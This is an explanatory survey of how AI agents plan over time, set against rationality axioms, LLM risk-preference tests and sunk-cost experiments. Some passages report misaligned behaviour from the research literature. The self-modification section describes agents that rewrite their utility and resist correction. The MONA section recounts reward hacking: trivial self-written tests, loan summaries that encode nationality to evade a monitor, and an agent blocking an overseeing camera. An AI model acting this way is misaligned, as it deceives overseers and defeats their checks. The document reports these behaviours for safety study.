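After the opponent replies, the program searches again from the new position. It may search further along the line it had chosen, find a flaw and change its plan. Its objective is still the expected result of the game, so it has no reason to give anything up to commit itself to the earlier plan. It would do better to stay free to change the plan, because the later search starts closer to the end of the game and usually produces a better estimate.

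If the designer replaces the expected result with CVaR, whether the agent is naive depends on how it makes its forecast. The agent declines the fee if it forecasts by searching for the best complete plan, but pays it if the forecast comes from a network trained on games in which it gambled at the second stage.

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes similar training for agents that decide in each period whether to stop. In each round, a naive agent learns how it would really behave and revises its strategy. It becomes sophisticated after at most *T* − 1 rounds in a problem with *T* periods, because each round corrects at least one more period. In the fee example, one round is enough. The training corrects the agent's forecast of its own behavior without changing its preferences, so the visible effect is that the agent starts paying the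 fee.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Forecasts of later behaviour matter more when an agent can change the program that will choose its later actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model such an agent by letting each action also select the policy or the utility function that it will use from the next step on. They compare three ways of evaluating the future:

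| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | either its current or its rewritten one | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its current one | its current one | indifferent |
| Realistic | its current one | the one it will really have | avoids harmful changes |

Suppose a chess program discovers a text command that makes its utility 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent enters the command because it judges the future by the utility function it will have then. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives it the highest possible value, 10. The realistic agent predicts that it would play chess badly afterwards, and it judges that future by its current utility function, which favours winning, so it doesn't enter the command. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing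 as before whether or not it enters the command, and may enter it by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it switches to will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. They do not count ordinary learning by a Q-learner or SARSA agent as self-modification, because the rule that maps the agent's history to an action stays the same.

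The theorem assumes that the agent maximises an expected discounted sum of utilities. The CVaR agent does not, and a realistic version of it would want to rewrite itself at the start of the two-stage game. It would pay up to 56 to become an agent that takes the 3,000, the same amount it would pay to make a binding choice. An ignorant version would see no benefit in rewriting itself, because it already expects to take the 3,000.

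Accurate foresight also causes problems for the designer. A realistic agent with a badly specified utility function resists correction because it predicts that a corrected version would pursue different goals. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may also remove its own tendency to explore, since random actions lower its expected utility.

### Agents made myopic on purpose

An agent with foresight can also exploit flaws in its reward by taking an early step that pays off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to prevent this by training the agent to maximise only the reward for its present step. An overseer supplies the foresight by adding an approval score, which estimates how useful the step will be later. If *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ the approval, the agent chooses the action that maximises

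*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

The overseer must base approval on judgement, without observing the action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when it acts, an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, for instance by misleading a human rater.

They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for valid, correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. It got a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had instructed the model to behave like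 a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. The correct answer matched nationality in every case but matched the applicant's cash flow in only 70 per cent. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its wording, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality rarely penalised these summaries. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at about the best score possible without using nationality.

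These tasks have only two steps, so the third task tested longer sequences in a small grid world. An agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera's view with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

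Myopic training was not enough when the approval depended on outcomes. A variant of the loan task scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent learned to convey the nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy responded to that tone.

The method does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the answers to the tests. It may also rule out good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for later systems whose plans people might be unable to judge, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

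### Why foresighted money pumps miss the myopic agent

A money pump for agents with foresight relies on the agent paying now to avoid a later choice. A myopic agent with no approval score declines to pay 10 for the binding choice, because it compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 0. It may know that the second stage is coming, and even that it would gamble there, but neither fact affects its objective. If the offer is free, the agent is indifferent at the start between binding itself to the 3,000 and binding itself to the gamble, since both pay out later.

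If the agent acts on approval, whether it pays the 10 depends on the overseer. Suppose the overseer judges prospects by CVaR at 0.9 and expects the agent to gamble. The binding choice then improves the prospect by 56, and if the overseer awards that much approval, the agent pays. If the overseer instead expects the agent to take the 3,000, the overseer awards no approval and the agent declines to pay. Both the preference over prospects and the forecast are the overseer's, so if the payment is evidence of irrational preferences, those preferences are the overseer's.

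A myopic agent is easy to exploit in simpler ways because, like the professor, it would accept a series of swaps that each looked good alone. Even if its preferences at each step satisfy independence, a myopic agent that maximises expected reward at each step would refuse to give up a reward of 1 now for a certain reward of 1,000 later. Its losses are therefore little evidence about whether it violates independence. The designer accepted such losses and chose the short horizon to give the agent less reason to manipulate its later rewards.

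However, an agent trained myopically may still plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict one word at a time still produce coherent paragraphs, and that a model may pursue long-term plans that its training did not reward. A tester therefore cannot tell from the training objective whether such a model has foresight, and has to offer it the fee to find out.

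## Language models choosing between stated lotteries

Developers train a language model to predict how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. The model computes a score for each possible continuation, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. This procedure doesn't require the model to calculate what an option is worth. A Q-learner's table has no entry for a prize that is out of reach, so the agent ignores closed branches whatever the rewards are. A language model, by contrast, receives a text description of the game (a prompt), which may mention the closed branch and the number of draws, and any word in the prompt can change the answer.

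Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that one can still treat the scores as utilities when the model answers with a single letter. The odds that it picks A over B are exp(*u*_A − *u*_B), where *u*_A and *u*_B are the scores of the two letters. An agent that adds a certain kind of random noise to each option's utility and then picks the option with the highest total chooses with the same odds. Because the scores are numbers, the model cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A within a prompt. But Cases 1 to 4 from the first section are four different prompts, and nothing in the architecture ties the scores in one to the scores in another. Each premise of the dynamic-choice argument requires the same choice in two of those cases, so only tests of behaviour can show whether a language model satisfies it.

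### Questions about the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on the four axioms that together imply expected utility. To test completeness, they offered pairs such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow in both orders, and counted a violation if the model could not decide or changed its answer with the order. For transitivity, they looked for cycles in the model's preferences among three options. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a lottery that paid $30 with probability *p* and $10 otherwise, raised *p* from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, and checked that the model switched only once. For independence, they had the model choose between two lotteries and then between mixtures of each with the same third lottery, and counted a reversal as a violation.

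Across the model families, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered directly. Telling a model to act out an emotion, or altering its internal activity to similar effect, modestly lowered compliance.

The independence questions may be too easy to reveal much. In the published example, one option pays $30 with probability 0.67 and otherwise $10, and the other pays $20 with probability 0.67 and otherwise $10. Any agent that prefers more money to less takes the first option, including the rank-dependent agent from the first section, which violates independence. The prompt also instructs the model to maximise its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues need this instruction to know in advance which lottery is better, but a model that obeys it will compare expected amounts, so its choices will satisfy independence. A high score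 therefore shows that a model can apply a given objective, but it is much weaker evidence about the preferences the model would have without one.

Their experiments on risk are more informative because the prompts set no goal. The model chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose expected value was 5 to 15 per cent higher or lower. With reasoning switched on, the smaller Qwen3 model changed from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. Models that answered directly often took the gamble about equally often whatever it was worth. Tak and colleagues also fitted a formula for the weight a model gives to a probability:

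*w*(*p*) = exp[−β · (−log *p*)^α]

For the reasoning Qwen3 model, the weights were close to the probabilities. In the two-stage example, the gamble's expected value is 6.7 per cent above the sure 3,000, so this model should gamble in all four cases and satisfy independence there. This prediction extrapolates from an experiment in which the probabilities went no higher than 0.7 and the prizes were much smaller.

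When the prompt told the same model to act afraid, the fitted curve gave a low weight to even a high probability of winning. A curve of that shape can violate independence without showing it in the basic example. For illustration, take β = 1.5 and α = 1, so that *w*(*p*) is *p*^1.5. A 0.80 chance of 4,000 is then worth 2,862, so the agent takes the sure 3,000. It values a 0.25 chance of 3,000 at 375 and a 0.20 chance of 4,000 at 358, so it again prefers the safer option. But if the common 0.75 chance pays 10,000 instead of 0, the safe mixture is worth 7,547 and the risky one 7,601, so the agent switches to the risky one, a violation that tests using only 0 as the common outcome would miss.

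### Whether a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took a different approach, assigning each model a utility function and checking whether it extended to lotteries. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of descriptions of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, drawn from a list of 500. They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

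Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They fitted the means and variances to the choices. They then estimated a utility for each lottery from the model's choices too, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

The average gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. This was also true for lotteries with no stated probabilities, where the correlation between exam score and gap was −0.68. In one such lottery, a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, the utility was close to the average over the individual candidates.

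A model can have a small average gap and still reverse its preference in the common pattern. Suppose nothing has a value of 0 and 4,000 has a value of 1. The rank-dependent agent from the first section values the gamble at 0.70 (its expected utility is 0.80), a 0.25 chance of 3,000 at 0.21 (0.19), and a 0.20 chance of 4,000 at 0.25 (0.20). The average gap is less than 0.06, yet the agent reverses its preference. A large gap also does not necessarily mean that the model violates independence. The scale is based on how often the model prefers one sure outcome to another, but expected utility theory requires only that some scale fit the choices between lotteries. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its winnings satisfies independence, but it would fail the comparison if the fitted scale rose in proportion to the money.

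Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states and two final states. For example, one starting state might lead to the good final state with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.2. They tested whether a model's utilities for the four states fitted a value function, in which the utility of each starting state is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the final states. The fit was better for more capable models. It was lost when they substituted unrealistic transition probabilities, which suggests that the models' rankings reflected what usually leads to what in the world. The value function resembles the Bellman equation, but the processes contain no decisions and only one chance event on each path, so the test can't show whether a model keeps to a plan or values a two-stage lottery the same as the equivalent one-stage lottery.

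In the same study, GPT-4o also chose between $1,000 now and other amounts delayed by up to 60 months, and its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve. An agent that reapplies such a curve at every date will abandon some of its plans. However, one option was always immediate, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would switch between two delayed payments as they came closer.

### A different axiom with a similar name

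In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models answered with one letter and no written reasoning. Seven were open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

Every model reliably preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Preference cycles were rare, although Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked only 86 per cent of the tested triples consistently. The models did worst when the researchers showed them two identical portfolios or added a third option that was worse than both others. The table gives scores for seven of the models, where 1 is the best possible score.

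| Model | Treats identical options alike | Odds unchanged by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The last column measures independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a worse option is added. If the odds change by a factor F, the score is 2/(1 + F). A score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

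These scores don't directly test the independence axiom, which is about mixing a common outcome into both options while the menu stays the same size. The rank-dependent agent gets a perfect score in the last column because the value it gives each option doesn't depend on the menu, but it still violates the axiom. A model that always favours the higher expected amount, but less decisively on longer menus, would satisfy the axiom in its preferences and score badly in the table.

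Buchanan and Foster also fitted each model's choices with the formula μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. All twelve values of β were positive, so every model was risk-averse. The formula explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open models' scores. It is the expected value of a quadratic utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom. But the simpler rule μ − βσ² violates the axiom, and the menus barely distinguish the two rules, because σ² ranges up to 3,025 in the experiment's units and μ² never exceeds 324.

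The effect of a worse third option may matter more for history-independence. A description of case 2 has to mention an ending that is no longer possible. If adding a useless option to the menu can change how often a model picks each of the others, mentioning a prize that can no longer be won might do the same, though this experiment did not test that.

### Position bias and random answers

The scores for identical options measure position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its label or its place in the list. All but one of the open models leaned towards the first option. Buchanan and Foster suggest that this bias also explains why a third option changes the odds. The correlation across their twelve models is weak, at about 0.24, and Gemma 2 and Ministral 3 do not fit the pattern at all.

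To correct for position, each menu is shown twice, with the options swapped, and the model's preference is measured as half the difference between the two log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of answering A are 1.5 when A is the gamble and 0.5 when A is the 3,000. Half the difference is 0.5 in favour of the gamble. The model still answers A more often both times, because being listed first adds 1.0 to the log-odds of A. The correction assumes that this position effect is the same in both presentations.

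If the order of the options isn't varied, position bias can look like a violation of independence. For example, a model might maximise the expected amount but add a bonus of 100 to whichever option comes first. If the safer option always comes first, the model gambles in case 1, where the gamble's expected amount is 200 higher, but takes the chance of 3,000 in case 4, where the expected amount from the chance of 4,000 is only 50 higher. Position bias can also produce a result that looks sensible. In a test by Tak and colleagues with known and unknown probabilities, one version of Olmo 3 seemed indifferent between the two, but it was largely following the order of the options.

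Random answers produce a less obvious error. Suppose a model's preferences satisfy independence, it prefers the 3,000, and its log-odds are proportional to the difference in expected utility. If it takes the 3,000 in 90 per cent of trials in case 1, it takes the safer option in only 63 per cent in case 4, where the difference is a quarter as large. A tester who asks each question once will find the common human pattern in 33 per cent of runs and the opposite pattern in 6 per cent. Noise alone produces this imbalance, which can be mistaken for a systematic violation. Such noise can move a choice frequency towards one half but not past it, so the proper test is whether the model favours different options in the two cases over many trials. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, as a group, favoured different options.

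Tak and colleagues always take the model's most probable answer. This removes sampling noise but treats a 51 to 49 preference the same as a 99 to 1 preference. Near a tie, a small position effect can then decide every answer.

Some newer models choose less randomly when the options' expected values differ. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models gambled when the gamble's expected value was above, below or equal to that of the sure option.

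| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |

Presentation still affects choices. Kimi K2.5 took 94 per cent of the favourable gambles in one format and 74 per cent in another. These figures don't test independence, because they don't compare the choice between two lotteries with the choice between the same two after each is mixed with a third. All five models in the table had successors by October 2026, and there seem to be no published axiom tests on the models released in the second half of that year.

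### Familiar problems and ambiguous failures

Many textbooks include the choice between 3,000 for sure and a 0.8 chance of 4,000, usually beside the percentages of people who chose each option. A language model that gives the human answers may be repeating them, and one that gives the expected-value answers may have recognised a trick question. Changing the amounts and the story makes recall less likely.

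A tester can also tell the model what other people chose. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test in which models are told what share of people accepted or rejected each of several coin-toss bets, in a survey of either 10,583 people or 43, and then choose for themselves. A tester could adapt this to cases 1 and 4 by reporting majorities opposite to the real ones. If the model's choices followed the invented majorities, its original answers would be poor evidence of its own attitude to risk.

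Even a real reversal between cases 1 and 4 would not establish its cause. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that choices of the kind Allais described need not violate independence. The philosopher Isaac Levi explained them by dropping the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of options. If an agent finds two lotteries incomparable but a tester makes it pick one, its picks may form a pattern that no complete ranking would produce.

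In one transcript from Tak and colleagues, a Qwen3 model has to choose between $20 and $30. It reasons that it cannot receive money and so should answer that it is indifferent, but then it answers $30. This hesitation would have been hidden if the question had not allowed indifference as an answer. But when indifference is allowed, researchers may record a model as indifferent between the options when it has only noted that, as a machine, it cannot receive money.

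Helzner instead estimates how strongly an agent's choices respond to expected utility, on a scale from random choice to strict maximisation. He tested this on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tasks, insurance claims and bets on urns, and varied how random the models' answers were. The estimate tracked this randomness in two of the four combinations of model and task. It shows how closely an agent follows expected utility theory but, like a single reversal, not which axiom the agent breaks.

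### Showing one lottery in one stage and in two

No published experiment seems to have given a language model the same lottery in one stage and in two stages to see whether it values them alike. Tak and colleagues multiply the probabilities beforehand and show the model a one-stage mixture. Their independence test therefore compares case 1 with case 4 and skips the cases in between, so it can't reveal a failure of reduction.

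The two-stage example can serve as a simple version of the missing test. The tester asks the model for a binding choice before the first stage (case 3) and, in a separate session, for the one-stage choice (case 4). The model violates reduction if it chooses the safe option only in case 3, as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents do, or only in case 4, as the nested CVaR agent does.

A model that multiplies the probabilities and compares expected amounts will choose the risky plan both times. It satisfies reduction in this example, but the test then shows little more than that it can do the arithmetic. Replacing 4,000 with 3,750 makes the expected amounts equal in every case, so comparing them no longer favors either plan. Most of the newer models took well under half of the gambles with equal expected values, so they may have an attitude to risk that could differ between the two forms. Position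 bias has its greatest effect near a tie, so the tester must show every question in both orders.

A more direct test leaves out the choice between plans. The tester offers a model a sure amount in exchange for a lottery, and does this separately for two lotteries. The two-stage lottery gives a 0.25 chance of playing a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8. The one-stage lottery gives a 0.20 chance of 4,000. The nested CVaR agent values the two-stage lottery at 519 and the one-stage lottery at 444, so if offered 480 it would keep the first and give up the second. By varying the offer, the tester could find the amount at which a model switches for each lottery. The gap between the two amounts measures the violation.

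The other premises need cases 2 and 3. Here the tester must decide whether both questions belong in one conversation. If they do, the model can see its earlier answer when the second stage arrives, and may repeat it for the sake of consistency. That is a test of whether it carries out a plan it has stated. With separate sessions, the tester learns whether the model would make the same choice at both points without a record of its plan. A model might pass one version and fail the other. (Sunk-cost experiments vary the history itself, by telling a model what it has already spent.)

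### Training a model to satisfy the axioms

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using axioms to train models as well as test them. The proposal rests on representation theorems, which state that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective explains them. A designer can generate thousands of choice problems without supplying correct answers, measure how far the model's answers are from satisfying the axioms, and train the model to reduce that distance.

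One of Andrews's examples uses a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito about choices of investments. Suppose a model divides its money between a claim that pays if it rains and a claim that pays if it doesn't. When the rain claim costs twice as much as the dry claim, the model buys more of the rain claim. When the dry claim costs twice as much, it buys more of the dry claim. For a risk-averse agent, the first choice makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if rain is at most half as likely. No probability of rain meets both conditions, so the model isn't maximising expected utility as a risk-averse agent would.

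If a model's choices meet the theorem's conditions, no further test of those same choices could show that the model is irrational in the theorem's sense. The model could still fail on new choices, and passing is weaker evidence of rationality when the questions are less demanding. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 in a 2023 study of budget choices by Chen and colleagues, which used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Andrews also recommends fixing the model's role within each batch of questions, since a model may choose differently as a cautious pensioner than as a bold trader. The effect of the fear prompt on Qwen3 supports this advice. A model that passes may still have a harmful objective.

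Questions about one-stage choices would not detect an agent that violates only reduction. The Kreps–Porteus agent from the section on nested risk measures would pass them all. To train a model to satisfy the premises of the dynamic-choice argument, a designer would have to penalise disagreement between each adjacent pair of the four cases. Penalising disagreement only between cases 1 and 4 would not be enough, because a model could avoid that penalty by violating two premises in ways that cancel out.

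Buchanan and Foster trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model towards two levels of risk aversion, β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045. On new menus, the measured values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. By the paper's own standard errors, these miss the targets by about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends only about 2 in each direction, so neither target falls within its interval, although the paper states that both do. The differences are small in practical terms. Position bias almost disappeared in both trained models. The score for sensitivity to a worse third option was 0.920 before training, and it rose to 0.948 with the first target but fell to 0.800 with the second. Training a model towards a particular utility function therefore did not reliably make its choices independent of the menu.

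## Language models with money or effort already spent

Developers turn a language model into an agent by calling it repeatedly. On each turn the model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a command. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) write the record before turn *t* as

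τ = (system prompt, user prompt, (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*r*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁))

where *r* is the reasoning, *a* the action and *o* the observation that came back. The model's probabilities for its next action depend on the whole of τ. Every payment, failed attempt and missed prize is therefore in front of the model each time it chooses, until the text grows too long and the software shortens it.

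One way this record might affect choices is through sunk costs, which are money or effort that no later choice can recover. People often continue a failing project because they have already put money or effort into it, a tendency psychologists call the sunk-cost effect or escalation of commitment.

### When past spending is informative

Past spending often provides evidence about what further spending will achieve. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in either of two parts of a program, and each search of the part containing it has a 50% chance of finding it. After ten failed searches of one part, the chance that the bug is there is about one in a thousand, so the agent should search the other part. Spending can also reduce the remaining cost. A project that costs 1,000 and pays 900 is not worth starting, but once 800 has been spent, it is worth spending the remaining 200 to get the 900.

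A sunk-cost effect is a difference between the agent's choice and that of a newcomer who has the same information, holdings and remaining options but did not make the investment. The newcomer would also abandon the searched part of the program and finish the nearly complete project, so neither choice shows a sunk-cost effect. The square-root agent from the first section doesn't show one either. Losing 10,000 makes it take the sure 3,000 instead of gambling, but a newcomer with nothing would do the same.

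*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) represents the bias as a penalty for quitting, equal to λ times the amount already spent. Suppose a project costs 1,000 to start. The agent then learns whether finishing it, for another 500, will pay 2,560 or 400, each with probability 0.5. An unbiased agent finishes only in the good case and expects to gain 30 overall. With λ = 0.2, quitting in the bad case counts as a loss of 200, so the agent finishes instead, losing another 100, and its expected result falls to −20. A naive agent still starts the project because it is unaware of its bias, while a sophisticated agent doesn't start because it predicts that it will not quit.

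### The investment experiments

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had people invest company money in one of two divisions, told them how that division had performed, and asked them to invest again. They were most likely to persist when they had made the first investment themselves and it had turned out badly. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini and added three variations, for 6,500 trials in all.

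In the first study, the model played a financial executive. In half of the 2,000 trials it chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and in the other half a predecessor had chosen. The model then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table gives the average amount it gave to the division that received the first investment, with 500 trials in each row.

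| Who chose the division | Its results since then | New money it received |
|---|---|---|
| The model | poor | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | poor | $5.18 million |
| The model | good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | good | $14.19 million |

Past results are evidence about future earnings, and the prompt told the model to judge by future earnings, so the large difference between good and poor results is not a sunk-cost effect. The executive who inherits a predecessor's decision is similar to the newcomer described above. After poor results, the model gave $0.53 million less to a division it had chosen itself than to one its predecessor had chosen, the opposite of the human pattern. This comparison is slightly confounded, because only the model that had made the first choice was told that its job depended on sound judgement.

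In the second study, also with 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. When the vice-president proposed putting more money into a division with poor results, the model agreed in none of 500 trials. Its other answers are harder to interpret, because the paper sometimes describes them as support for the vice-president's plan and sometimes as support for escalation.

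The third study had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before deciding. In every trial, the model was responsible for an earlier bad investment. The copies escalated in 46.2 per cent of 249 trials when one was the vice-president and the other an assistant, and in 99.2 per cent of 251 trials when they were peers. But the published figures contain an error. The paper lists the average shares of money for one division as 0.462 and 0.992, identical to the escalation rates. It lists the average over both groups as 0.487, but those two shares would average 0.728. Even if the escalation rates are right, the study had no pairs who inherited someone else's investment, so it does not separate attachment to past spending from other effects of discussion.

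In the fourth study, the model played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The character held stock options that depended on the division and was facing a divorce, college fees and the possible loss of the job. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget, and at least 60 per cent in nearly all trials. Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, but the stock options give the executive a reason to fund the division that is unrelated to past spending. The study did not include a newcomer with the same options, who would have had that reason too.

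### A null result under twelve conditions

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether models show classic psychological effects only because they recognise the experiments. Each prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook problem or an invented one with the same structure. The prompt also described the model's personality in one sentence as agreeable or disagreeable, or omitted the description, which made twelve combinations.

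To test for sunk-cost effects, Bose measured how much more often a model continued a project when the prompt mentioned an earlier investment. For gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the difference was zero in nine of the twelve combinations and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others. Each cell had 160 answers, so the difference was never more than three answers. In earlier research that Bose cites, the effect in humans was about 35 points.

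The right answer was fairly obvious from the prompts, which described continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning the project as more cost-effective. Suppose continuing is worth 100 less than quitting, and past spending adds 50 to its appeal. The agent quits with or without the spending, so the measured effect is zero, but the same bias would make it continue whenever the two options were otherwise equally good. Bose's result therefore limits how strong the bias can be in this model but doesn't rule it out. It does show that the model differs from people, who continue more often after an investment even in problems of this kind.

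### Stimuli, model or social framing

Differences in the situations tested may be enough to explain the conflict, without any difference between the two models. When o4-mini decided alone and without personal stakes, it also showed no escalation. It showed large effects only when Barkett and colleagues changed the situation. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight other models.

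The prompt in their fourth study also referred to a leader confronting sunk costs, which might have led the model to act out the expected mistake. Bose found such an effect in a conformity test, where gpt-oss-120B followed a unanimous wrong majority in 83 per cent of critical trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it did not. But naming the sunk-cost experiment had no effect on the same model, so the wording alone is probably not enough to cause the mistake.

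The social framing may work by changing the goals of the character the model plays. A vice-president who would lose money and standing if a division closed has different goals from an executive told to maximise future earnings. To test this, an experimenter could give the character the same stock options and family expenses in every trial, but have the character champion the division in half of the trials and a predecessor champion it in the other half. If the model still allocated 69 per cent to the division when the predecessor had championed it, the character's interests would explain the result. Only an additional allocation when the character had championed the division would be a sunk-cost effect. The discussions between peers need the same control.

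### Search agents with planted histories

In these experiments, a prompt describes what has already been spent. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) instead planted a record of work in the agent's context. Their agents answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents. One question asked which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. A chain of four documents led to the answer, and a separate chain, which began with the event's organising committee, led nowhere.

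Before the agent's first real turn, the researchers inserted up to ten searches along the dead end, with results matching what the search tool would have returned. In a control version, they inserted ten searches of nearly the same total length about unrelated people and organisations. In every version, the agent then had twelve tool calls of its own. The researchers counted it as switching if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

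The table gives the share of trials in which each agent switched. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on the order of search results.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Extra wrong answers when the misleading result came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 21.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 16.5 points |
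| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 15.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 26.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 45.5 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 34.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 7.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 66.0 points |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead-end history, so the length of the history does not explain the effect. But the cause may not be sunk cost. The dead-end history contained names to look up next, and the final message included an instruction to continue from where the agent had left off. The agent was never told that the lead had failed, so it may have followed the lead because it seemed promising, not because of the effort already spent.

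Two further results favour that explanation. First, Xiao and Yu gave agents a written summary of the same work, described either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in switching for any model, and Qwen3-Next, the most affected, switched slightly less often when the work was described as the previous assistant's. Second, a penalty proportional to past effort, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, should grow with each planted step, but most of Qwen3-Next's drop in switching had occurred after only two.

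In another version, the researchers steered the results of the agent's first five searches towards the dead end instead of planting a history. Among trials that reached a later, normal search, 85 per cent switched for Opus 5 and 49 per cent for Haiku 4.5, but only 39 per cent of Haiku 4.5's trials got that far. This version is weaker evidence about persistence than the planted histories because it had no neutral control and the comparison excludes agents that stopped early.

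In the experiment on result order, two documents gave conflicting answers and the agent had three tool calls. The first page of results was the same in both versions, except that the two documents swapped places. Putting the misleading one first increased wrong answers in every model in the table. When the researchers put all the evidence directly in the prompt, they detected no order effect in nine of ten models. Part of the difference comes from what the agent chooses to read. With the misleading document first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the correct document and in 43 per cent of the others. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66 per cent of trials even when it had opened the correct document. Ordinary search engines usually put better results first, so a model has some reason to favour earlier results, although the order carried no information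 here.

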